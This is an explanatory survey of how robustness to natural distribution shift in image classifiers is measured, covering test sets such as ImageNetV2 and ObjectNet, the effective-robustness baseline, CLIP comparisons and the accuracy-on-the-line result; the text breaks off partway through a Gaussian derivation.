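# Which interventions improve robustness to natural distribution shift, and whether the gains carry over between kinds of shift

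## What natural distribution shift is and how it is tested

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it later has to work on. Models tend to lose accuracy when new examples come from a different place, camera or period, or were collected in a different way. In this literature, robustness means keeping accuracy under such a change. Researchers have tried to improve it with larger models, other architectures, altered training images, more varied data and special training objectives. How well any of these seems to work depends a good deal on the test set, because the commonly used test sets differ from the training data in very different ways.

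In the standard setup, training examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution $D$ over pairs of an input and its label, called the training distribution. An ordinary test set is a fresh draw from the same $D$, and the share of correct answers on it is the in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Under distribution shift, the test examples come from a different distribution $D'$ for the same task, and the share of correct answers on them is the accuracy under shift, or out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Nobody can write down $D$ or $D'$ for photographs, so in practice each is defined by how the data are collected, such as which website and search terms are used and who checks the labels.

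Most of the evidence in this field is based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Its 2012 version has about 1.2 million training images, many from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images that researchers use as a test set. ResNet-152, a widely used neural network, classifies 78.3% of the validation images correctly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the collection procedure, and the network classified 67.0% of the new images correctly. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, a ResNet-152 got 29% right, counting only classes that also exist in ImageNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019, *ObjectNet*).

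The training distribution is harder to identify when a model learns in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large general dataset, and fine-tuning continues the training on the task's own, usually much smaller, dataset. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, can classify images without fine-tuning. It learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*). It was trained to give an image and its own text similar numerical representations, and to keep those of mismatched images and texts apart. This allows zero-shot classification, in which the user writes out the class names and the model picks the one whose representation is closest to the image's, with no training on the task's labelled examples. CLIP's training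 images were not drawn from ImageNet's distribution, so the ImageNet test set is "in-distribution" for CLIP only by convention.

### Natural and synthetic shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Its synthetic tests include 38 corruptions (such as noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and JPEG compression), photographs repainted by a style-transfer algorithm, and adversarial examples, where an optimiser searches for a tiny change to the pixels that makes the model fail.

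Anyone can apply a synthetic shift to any image at any strength, and the old label still holds because the object in the picture is the same. For a natural shift, somebody has to gather and label new images, and afterwards it may be unclear exactly what changed. But the new images look more like those a model receives in use.

Taori and colleagues divide the natural shifts they study into dataset shifts, consistency shifts and adversarially filtered shifts. But the changes grouped under "dataset shift" have little in common, so a finer division is more useful for asking whether a gain on one shift carries over to another.

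| Kind of shift | Test sets | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated collection | ImageNetV2 | Nothing by design: a second run of the same procedure |
| Viewpoint and context | ObjectNet | Background, rotation of the object, camera angle |
| Style | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings, art and other renditions replace photographs |
| Place and time | FMoW, iWildCam, Camelyon17 | Year and world region; camera location; hospital |
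| Consistency between frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, YTBB-Robust | Neighbouring frames of one video |
| Adversarial selection | ImageNet-A | Only images that one particular network got wrong |

### Repeated collection: ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by collecting Flickr images from a similar upload period to the originals and repeating the original labelling task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers saw a grid of 48 candidate images and ticked those that showed the target class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The team then drew 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original validation set.

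To find out why, they split the difference in error rate $L$ between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The last bracket is sampling error, which on 10,000 images is about one percentage point either way, far too small to explain the drop. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap: scores on the old validation images may be inflated because models were tuned against them for years. If that were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Each additional point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. That leaves the middle bracket, the difference between the distributions, although Recht and colleagues concede that they would not have detected a tuning penalty that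 was equal for all models.

This difference depends on a small detail of the procedure: how often workers had to tick an image for it to be included. The team built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. On images that at least 70% of workers had ticked, the average drop was 3.2 points instead of 11.8. On the ten most-ticked images per class, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The team had checked the labels in all three versions by hand.

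*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces much of the original drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how readily people recognise an image. If poor candidates outnumber good ones in the pool, an image with an observed frequency of 0.7 is more likely to be a poor image whose frequency was overestimated than a good one whose frequency was underestimated. Matching on observed frequencies therefore lets in images that are harder than the originals. In the paper's experiments, using fewer workers per image made the replicated test set harder still. According to one later account, correcting for this bias leaves only 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. So even the mildest natural shift is partly an unintended shift in difficulty.

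### The other image test sets

ObjectNet deliberately varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects. Barbu and colleagues asked workers to photograph household objects in one of four rooms, from one of three camera angles and in one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those classes, the ImageNet models of the time were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. For a ResNet-152, the gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Keeping only the favourable settings brought accuracy most of the way back to ImageNet levels, which is good evidence that these variations cause the difficulty. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on it.

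ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions (art, patterns and the like) of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 black-and-white sketches.

The shifts of place and time come from WILDS, a 2021 benchmark collection. In FMoW, a model classifies the use of a building or piece of land from a satellite image. The test images are from later years than the training images, and researchers also compare accuracy across world regions. In iWildCam, the model identifies the animal species in camera-trap photographs, and the test photographs come from cameras at locations not in the training set. In Camelyon17, the model predicts whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Each dataset has its own training set and held-out images from the same sources, so ID accuracy here has its textbook meaning.

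The two video sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, test more narrowly whether a model stays correct across runs of frames that look nearly the same to a person. The model's score on one "anchor" frame per run serves as ID accuracy. For accuracy under shift, Taori and colleagues count a run as correct only if the model classifies every frame within ten of the anchor correctly. They also treat the anchor frames alone as an ordinary change of dataset, comparing accuracy on them with accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes. Both sets are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images respectively.

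ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images in 200 classes, all misclassified by a ResNet-50, from a large download of labelled images from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. The images are natural, but they were selected using a network's mistakes, so part of any low score on ImageNet-A reflects the selection method. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 do little better than chance on the set, while accuracy climbs steeply among models stronger than it.

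### Are sketches a natural shift of photographs?

Researchers have not been consistent about whether sketches and other artistic renditions count as natural shift. Fang and colleagues list ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R among their natural shifts, but Taori and colleagues include neither among the natural shifts in their testbed. Both datasets strictly meet the definition, since they consist of newly collected images rather than altered test photographs. But the distinction is a fine one, because a painting of a scene counts as natural while a photograph of the same scene repainted by an algorithm counts as synthetic.

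A better objection is that a model that misses a sketched teapot may not have failed at the same task, since ImageNet's labellers were told to avoid drawings and paintings, and Recht and colleagues repeated that instruction for ImageNetV2. Some stylised images got into ImageNet despite the instruction. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and found a toy, drawing or other stylised depiction in 410 of the 31,448 images that show a single class. All ten models they tested did worse on those images than on single-class images in general, by 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2, a network trained on class labels, and by 2.3 points for the language model GPT-5.4.

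Renditions are already a small part of the ImageNet task, and models already do worse on them. It seems reasonable to count sketches as a natural shift, but a change of medium goes well beyond a new camera or a new hospital. Averaging results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2 into one "robustness" number hides most of the useful information.

### Why a drop needs a human reference

A model whose accuracy falls from 78% to 67% on new images may have failed to generalise, but the new images may also be harder for anyone, or more of their labels may be wrong. Human scores on the same images help distinguish these explanations.

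In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five people trained on the 1,000 classes and then labeled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it, so the team reviewed model predictions on both sets under the same rules and accepted any valid label. Four people scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on ImageNetV2, and one scored 0.5 points higher. A ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points, and a model pre-trained on a billion Instagram images lost 5.9. All five people co-wrote the paper, and three had seen the test images months earlier while preparing the labels. The other two had the same small gaps, so memory is an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 images per set, each score is uncertain by a point or more, but the difference between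 people and models is larger than that.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that little of the failure is left to explain. They scored 315 models on both test sets. When they counted any valid label as correct, the drop shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11, and 78 models lost less than one point. However, their labels for the two sets come from different re-annotation projects, which gave more than one label to about 16% of ImageNet images and about 48% of ImageNetV2 images. Accepting more labels can raise a model's score even if its predictions don't change. Anzaku and colleagues also quote an earlier hand-labelled sample in which the shares were much closer, at 30.0% and 34.4%. The drop of 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues found across their models looks more trustworthy, because they used one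 set of rules for both test sets.

The human reference for ObjectNet is weaker. Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary result of about 95% for seven annotators, who were asked which objects were present in the scene. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, examined the images of the 113 shared classes and found some wrong labels, some objects that he thought people could hardly recognise, and a lot of clutter. He drew a box around each target object and ran models on the boxes alone. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over his own runs on whole images, but by only about 10 points over the published results, because his whole-image scores were lower than the published ones. Cropping also removes background, which ObjectNet varies by design, so not all of the gain comes from correcting a flaw. Borji estimates that even a 30-point gain over the published scores would leave accuracy on ObjectNet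 at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

Volkov and colleagues roughly estimated how many labels are wrong in each test set. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, an image-text model, give the same answer, and compared how often that answer contradicts the test set's label with how often it contradicts their corrected ImageNet labels. They attribute the excess to bad labels, which gives at least 436 mislabelled images out of 10,000 in ImageNetV2, 433 of 7,500 in ImageNet-A, 2,861 of about 51,000 in ImageNet-Sketch and 436 of 18,574 in the part of ObjectNet that overlaps with ImageNet. The method assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on shifted images than on ordinary ones. This is doubtful for any shift, especially for ImageNet-A, whose makers picked the images because a network got them wrong. The ObjectNet estimate is 2.3% of the images, and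 even several times as many errors would explain less than half of a 40-point drop.

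## Effective robustness and how to measure it

Models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher accuracy under shift. If a new training method raises accuracy on ObjectNet by three points, the model may have become more robust, or it may just have become better at recognising objects in any photograph. The ObjectNet score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. ID accuracy is a confounder because it can change with the method and itself affects accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues re-examined published robustness techniques and found that higher ID accuracy explained many of the reported gains.

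The drop in accuracy from one test set to the other is not a good measure either. More accurate models lose slightly fewer points on ImageNetV2, so a method that only raises ID accuracy would also shrink the drop. A fair comparison needs the accuracy under shift that we would expect from an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy.

### The two definitions

Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of a model $f$ on the ID test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline function $\beta(x)$ gives the expected accuracy under shift for a model that has ID accuracy $x$ and no robustness intervention. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

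$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

An ordinary model has a $\rho$ of about zero. A positive $\rho$ means the model does better under shift than expected from its ID accuracy.

The baseline function comes from a straight-line fit on the logit scale, where an accuracy $x$ becomes $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln(x/(1-x))$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The inverse, $\mathrm{expit}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the result back into an accuracy:

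$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b)$$

The numbers to estimate are the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$. The logit scale stretches both ends of the accuracy range. An increase from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.04, while an increase from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a step of 0.70. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best straight-line fits. It also rules out predictions below 0% or above 100%.

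In practice the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the baseline models. Taori and colleagues use only models that learned from the standard 1,000-class ImageNet training set and whose designers did not aim at robustness.
2. Match the classes. For ObjectNet, the ID accuracy to use is accuracy on the ImageNet test images of the 113 shared classes.
3. Measure both accuracies for every baseline model and convert them to logits.
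4. Fit $w$ and $b$ by linear regression.
5. Put the ID accuracy of the model under study into $\beta$, and subtract the result from its actual accuracy under shift.

Effective robustness says nothing about whether an intervention made a particular model better or worse. For that, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness. If $f'$ is the version of model $f$ with the intervention, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

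Measuring relative robustness requires a counterpart model without the intervention. For a new kind of data augmentation, the counterpart is the same network trained without it. A new architecture has no obvious counterpart, and neither does CLIP, which differs from an ImageNet classifier in its data, training objective and use of text. For such models, $\tau$ depends on an arbitrary choice of counterpart.

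### A worked example

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A has 80% in-distribution accuracy and 75% accuracy under shift, and model B has 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

To calculate $\rho$ we need a baseline line, so we use an invented one with $w = 1$ and $b = -0.6$. Because the slope is 1, the shift multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every model, here $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$. At 80% accuracy before the shift, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, or 68.7% accuracy. At 90%, they fall from 9 to 1 to about 4.9 to 1, or 83.2%.

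| Model | ID accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Drop | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 68.7% | +6.3 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 83.2% | −7.2 |
| C | 60% | 55% | 5 | 45.2% | +9.8 |

Suppose that B is a modified version of A. Its relative robustness is then +1 point, meaning that it gets one more answer per hundred right on shifted data than A does. But an ordinary model with B's ID accuracy would have gained far more, so B is a better classifier than A but less robust than expected for its accuracy.

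Model C, which is not in the paper, shows the opposite failure. If C is also a modified version of A, the modification raised effective robustness from 6.3 to 9.8 points but lowered accuracy by 20 points on both test sets, so $\tau$ is −20 and C is a worse model to use than A. A and C have the same 5-point drop but different values of $\rho$, because the line predicts a larger drop at 60% accuracy than at 80%.

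This is why Taori and colleagues require both quantities to be positive. If only $\rho$ is positive, the model may have become worse at everything, though less so on the shifted data. A positive $\tau$ alone may reflect a gain no larger than any other improvement in ID accuracy would have brought, which is still useful but isn't evidence of robustness. Some real models have a positive $\rho$ but a negative $\tau$. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the ResNet-50 variants trained to resist adversarial examples were on average 4.3 points above the line, but 8.5 points less accurate under shift than the model without that training.

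### The testbed

Taori and colleagues calculated these quantities for 204 ImageNet models. They ran the models under 213 test conditions, mostly image corruptions at five strengths each, and collected about a billion predictions. They sort the models into three groups:

- 78 standard models, from AlexNet, at 56.5% on ImageNet, to large EfficientNets at over 84%. These supply the baseline line.
- 86 models with a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a change to the architecture.
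- 30 models trained on substantially more data, for example a billion Instagram images or Google's internal collection of 300 million images, JFT-300M.

These published counts add up to 194, ten short of the total.

The line fits the standard models better on some test sets than on others. The share of variance it explains ($r^2$) rounds to 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues attribute the loose fit on YTBB-Robust to classes that match ImageNet's poorly and perhaps to the small number of images. A loose fit makes $\rho$ harder to interpret, because if standard models are scattered several points around the line, a model a few points above it is not unusual.

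### How large is a meaningful gain?

Even on ImageNetV2, where the fit is nearly perfect, standard models have values of $\rho$ from about −0.9 to +1.0. The testbed includes four ResNet-50s trained without robustness techniques, which differ only in who trained them and how. Their ID accuracies are within half a point of each other, but their values of $\rho$ are −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. Training the same network again can therefore change effective robustness by about a point, so a reported gain of half a point on ImageNetV2 means very little.

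Few models have effective robustness above this noise. Among those more accurate than a ResNet-50, the highest value on ImageNetV2 is 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* calls models above the baseline "exceedingly rare". On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues found values of up to 29.1 points. The expected drop in accuracy is much larger there, which leaves more room for improvement, so effective robustness is not comparable across test sets.

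It also helps to compare a model's $\rho$ with that of its counterpart instead of with zero. The most widely used of the four ResNet-50s starts at −0.77, so an intervention that moved it exactly onto the line would be an improvement, even though the resulting $\rho$ would be zero.

### Dependence on the baseline models

The baseline models define zero on this scale, but it is not always obvious which models should count as standard. Taori and colleagues classify EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image alterations, as standard models, but classify ResNet-50s trained with mixup or Cutout, which also alter the training images, as robustness interventions. In their results, the AutoAugment versions of five EfficientNets (B1 to B5) have $\rho$ values on ImageNetV2 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than the plain versions. Both versions are used to fit the line, so it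 already includes part of any effect AutoAugment has on robustness. This effect is small, but most gains on ImageNetV2 are also small.

Other research groups use different baselines. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models that had no image-text pre-training. The same model can therefore have different values of $\rho$ in two papers, even if both report correct accuracies, so comparisons within one paper are safer. Taori and colleagues note that on other shifts the baseline might follow a different trend or depend on more than ID accuracy, such as architecture.

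### The bend on ImageNet-A

A single straight line does not fit the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy. The plot bends sharply because ImageNet-A's images were selected for being misclassified by a ResNet-50. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 stay near chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet goes with at least 8 additional points on ImageNet-A.

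A single line through such a plot would give misleading values of $\rho$. Models near the bend would lie below the line and appear fragile, while the best and worst models would lie above it and appear robust. Taori and colleagues instead fit two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. By this measure, robustness interventions make little difference on ImageNet-A.

The two-piece fit removes the worst distortion, but its steep part has a slope of 8, so an error of half a point in ID accuracy changes the prediction by 4 points. Chance alone can produce an error of that size, because the ID test set for these 200 classes has 10,000 images. The fast progress on ImageNet-A also reflects how its images were selected more than robustness. Taori and colleagues mention a similar case in language, a commonsense test called Swag, which its makers also filtered against existing models. When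 the test came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT reached 86%.

### Behaviour near the ceiling

Effective robustness is a difference in percentage points, so there is less room for it when accuracy is already high. On the invented line from the worked example, a model that loses no accuracy under the shift has a $\rho$ of 11.3 points if its ID accuracy is 80%, but only 1.6 points if its ID accuracy is 98%. If effective robustness declines as models improve, part of the decline may come from measuring it in percentage points.

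One remedy is to divide $\rho$ by the drop that the line predicts. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), trained partly on JFT-300M, was the most accurate model in the testbed, at 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicted a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and the actual drop was 7.5. Its $\rho$ of 1.1 points is about 13% of the predicted drop, a figure that is easier to compare across models than $\rho$ itself.

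A second difficulty is that the most accurate models, which are often the ones people most want to assess, may have no baseline models of similar accuracy. The best standard model in the testbed reaches 84.7% on ImageNet, so the prediction for NoisyStudent extends the line more than three points past that model. The extension may well be right, since the fit on ImageNetV2 is so close.

### Which test set counts as in-distribution

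The definition also assumes that the ID test set is in-distribution for every model. This is true of models trained only on ImageNet but not of CLIP, yet the usual comparison plots CLIP's ImageNet accuracy on the same horizontal axis as that of ImageNet classifiers. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when the ID test set changes.

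They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million image-text pairs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. To get an ID test set for YFCC, they matched the tags on its images with ImageNet's class names and kept an image only if exactly one class matched. They then held out 50 images from each class with at least 100. This gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes, with labels that no person had checked.

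With ImageNet as the ID test set, the line for the YFCC models is above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models seem more robust. With the YFCC images as the ID test set, the order is mostly reversed, and the ImageNet models seem more robust. The models and their ImageNetV2 scores are the same in both comparisons.

A model's effective robustness depends on which in-distribution test set is used, because models do relatively badly on test sets that don't match their training data. Suppose an ImageNet model and a YFCC model both score 50% on ImageNetV2. The ImageNet model will probably score higher on ImageNet, since those images resemble its training data. The baseline line therefore predicts a higher ImageNetV2 score for it, and its $\rho$ is lower. If a YFCC test set is used in place of ImageNet, the YFCC model will probably have the lower $\rho$.

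### Controlling for two test sets

Shi and colleagues propose to control for both ID accuracies at once. If $x$ is the accuracy on the test set that matches one training dataset and $y$ the accuracy on the test set that matches the other, the baseline becomes

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b)$$

and effective robustness is again the actual accuracy under shift minus the prediction. On the logit scale this baseline is a plane instead of a line. To fit it they needed models with many combinations of $x$ and $y$, so they also trained models on 5% to 50% of each dataset and on mixtures of the two.

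They first tried this with 148 models trained on CIFAR-10 (a dataset of very small images in ten classes), on ImageNet or on both. One of the shifted test sets was CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of CIFAR-10. When they controlled only for CIFAR-10 accuracy, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points on CIFAR-10.2. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy as well reduced this to 0.56 points and reduced the average prediction error over all models from 2.22 to 0.95 points.

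They then compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, and separately with CLIP models trained on 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web. The table gives the CLIP models' average effective robustness in percentage points.

| Shifted test set | YFCC models, ImageNet only | YFCC models, both ID sets | LAION models, ImageNet only | LAION models, both ID sets |
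|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.69 | −0.16 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.44 | 1.07 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.90 | 0.89 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 2.59 | 0.77 | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Using both ID test sets almost eliminates the CLIP models' apparent advantage and improves the fit, especially where it had been worst. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explains 22% of the variance on ImageNet-R and 28% on ImageNet-Sketch, while accuracy on both ID test sets explains 98% and 94%. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than ordinary classifiers after accounting for CLIP's training data.

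For the figures in the table, Shi and colleagues fit their baselines to all the models in a comparison, including the CLIP models, whereas Taori and colleagues fit theirs to standard models only. Fitting to all the models puts their average effective robustness close to zero, however robust they are. It also moves the zero point of the single-set figures. In the LAION comparison, the ImageNet models average −9.45 points on ImageNet-R, so the gap between them and the CLIP models is about 19 points, twice what a reader would infer from the table.

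Besides correcting for a mismatch, the second accuracy indicates which data a model was trained on. A model that does well on LAION images for its ImageNet accuracy almost certainly learned from LAION. A plane that uses both accuracies can therefore absorb a constant difference between the groups, whatever its cause. When Shi and colleagues fitted the plane without the models trained on mixtures of two datasets, it still predicted those models' accuracy under shift with average errors of 0.5 to 2.9 points, depending on the test set. This is good evidence that accuracy under shift changes smoothly with the mix of training data, though it doesn't show why.

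The plane was also applied to models trained by other groups. These included models from OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP, that were trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs. The OpenCLIP models came within 1.4 points of the plane's prediction on three of the four shifted test sets, but were 7.5 points above it on ImageNet-R. That gap is far smaller than the 39.8 points measured with ImageNet as the only ID test set. The remaining gap could be real robustness from the larger dataset, or an error in a plane fitted mostly to much smaller training runs.

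The two-set measure requires a test set drawn from each model's training data, and OpenAI has not released the data for the original CLIP. The measure is also poor at ranking models with the same training data. Among the LAION models, the ranking on ImageNetV2 by the two-set measure correlates negatively (−0.49) with the ranking by LAION accuracy alone. Shi and colleagues recommend the measure mainly for comparing models with different training data, not as a replacement for the original measure.

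### Does the correction remove the benefit itself?

Controlling for accuracy on the pre-training distribution may remove part of the effect one wants to measure. Suppose training on web images helps a model with sketches by making it better at recognising objects in all kinds of pictures. That ability also raises its accuracy on the LAION test set, so correcting for LAION accuracy subtracts the benefit. A trial of an exercise programme would have the same problem if it corrected for blood pressure, since exercise may protect the heart by lowering blood pressure.

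I think the objection is right about the benefit but doesn't count against the formula in particular.

The original measure works the same way. When a better architecture raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 by raising accuracy on ImageNet, $\rho$ excludes that gain by design, though the architecture is still useful. Likewise, when the two-set $\rho$ is zero, web data can still improve accuracy on sketches, by about as much as we would expect from the model's accuracy on web images.

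The objection is stronger when the pre-training data contain the kind of image that the shifted test set is meant to introduce. Shi and colleagues assume that their two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted ones. If the LAION test images include drawings, LAION accuracy is partly a measure of accuracy on drawings, and the correction removes the effect it should leave in place. The results are consistent with this, since the correction is largest on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, at about 10 points each, and only 1.5 points on ImageNetV2 and 2.5 on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these test sets may be less of a shift for models trained on web data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also cites an experiment in which CLIP, retrained on natural images alone, fell to about the level of ImageNet models under shift.

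Which measure to use therefore depends on the claim. Someone choosing a model to classify sketches should compare accuracy on sketches, and has no reason to penalise a model for having learned from useful data. Testing the claim that image-text training makes models generalise further beyond their data requires a correction for what the data already cover, and most of the evidence for the claim in these comparisons disappears with that correction. Interventions that leave the training data unchanged, such as a new architecture or training objective, do not need the correction, so a single ID test set is enough.

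## Why accuracy under shift usually follows in-distribution accuracy

Effective robustness needs a baseline line, and a line exists only if ordinary models with the same ID accuracy also have roughly the same accuracy under shift. General learning theory doesn't promise this. Its classical guarantees have the form

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where $d$ is a distance between the training distribution $D$ and the shifted distribution $D'$. If the distance is 0.3, a model with 80% ID accuracy could have anything from 50% to 100% under shift. On many datasets, real models vary far less than that.

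### Thousands of models on one line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the broadest evidence in *Accuracy on the Line*, for which they trained about 3,000 models. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested them on both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale. This scale turns an accuracy $x$ into $\Phi^{-1}(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probit and logit scales are similar and give almost equally good fits.

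| Training data and shifted test set | What changes | Models | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.2 | Repeated collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 | Source of the images | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | Repeated collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (position of rendered objects) | Background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
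| iWildCam, pre-trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The fit is loosest on iWildCam. Its score is averaged over animal species, many of which have ten or fewer test images, so measurement noise probably causes some of the scatter.

The CIFAR-10 models include modern convolutional networks, random forests, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers that compare raw pixels, and all of them follow the same line. Miller and colleagues then took a few model families and varied the depth, learning rate and regularisation one at a time. They also tested a network after each of 350 passes through the training data, and cut the training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000. Each change moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line, with an $r^2$ of 0.99. They found the same on FMoW.

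More data of the same kind therefore helps under shift, but only by as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts. Data of a different kind has less uniform effects. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet stay on the usual line when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW, but follow a different line on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet pre-training makes networks better at handling varied camera angles, which helps with new camera traps but not with satellite images, since those are all taken from directly above.

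Replacing some of a good model's answers with random guesses also trivially moves it off the line. Both accuracies fall in proportion towards chance, but the baseline is curved on the ordinary percentage scale, so the damaged model ends up above it. On the invented line from the earlier worked example, a model with 90% ID accuracy has 83.2% under shift. If it guesses among 1,000 classes on half the images, its accuracies drop to about 45.1% and 41.6%. The line gives only 31.0% under shift for an ID accuracy of 45.1%, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of 10.6 points. Its relative robustness is about −42 points, which shows that guessing made it less accurate under shift.

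### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple data model in which such a line must appear. The two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, are equally likely, and each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Inputs of the first class are normally distributed around $\mu$ and those of the second around $-\mu$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$.

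1. The classifier is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|\theta\|\sigma$, so
$$\mathrm{acc}_D = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}\right)$$
2. The shift replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$. Here $\alpha$ rescales the difference between the classes, $\gamma$ rescales the noise, and $\Delta$ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction.
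3. Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives
$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$
4. The classifier learned only from $D$, so its weights are independent of $\Delta$. Two independent directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular, which makes the last term tiny. With probability at least $1-\delta$ its size is at most
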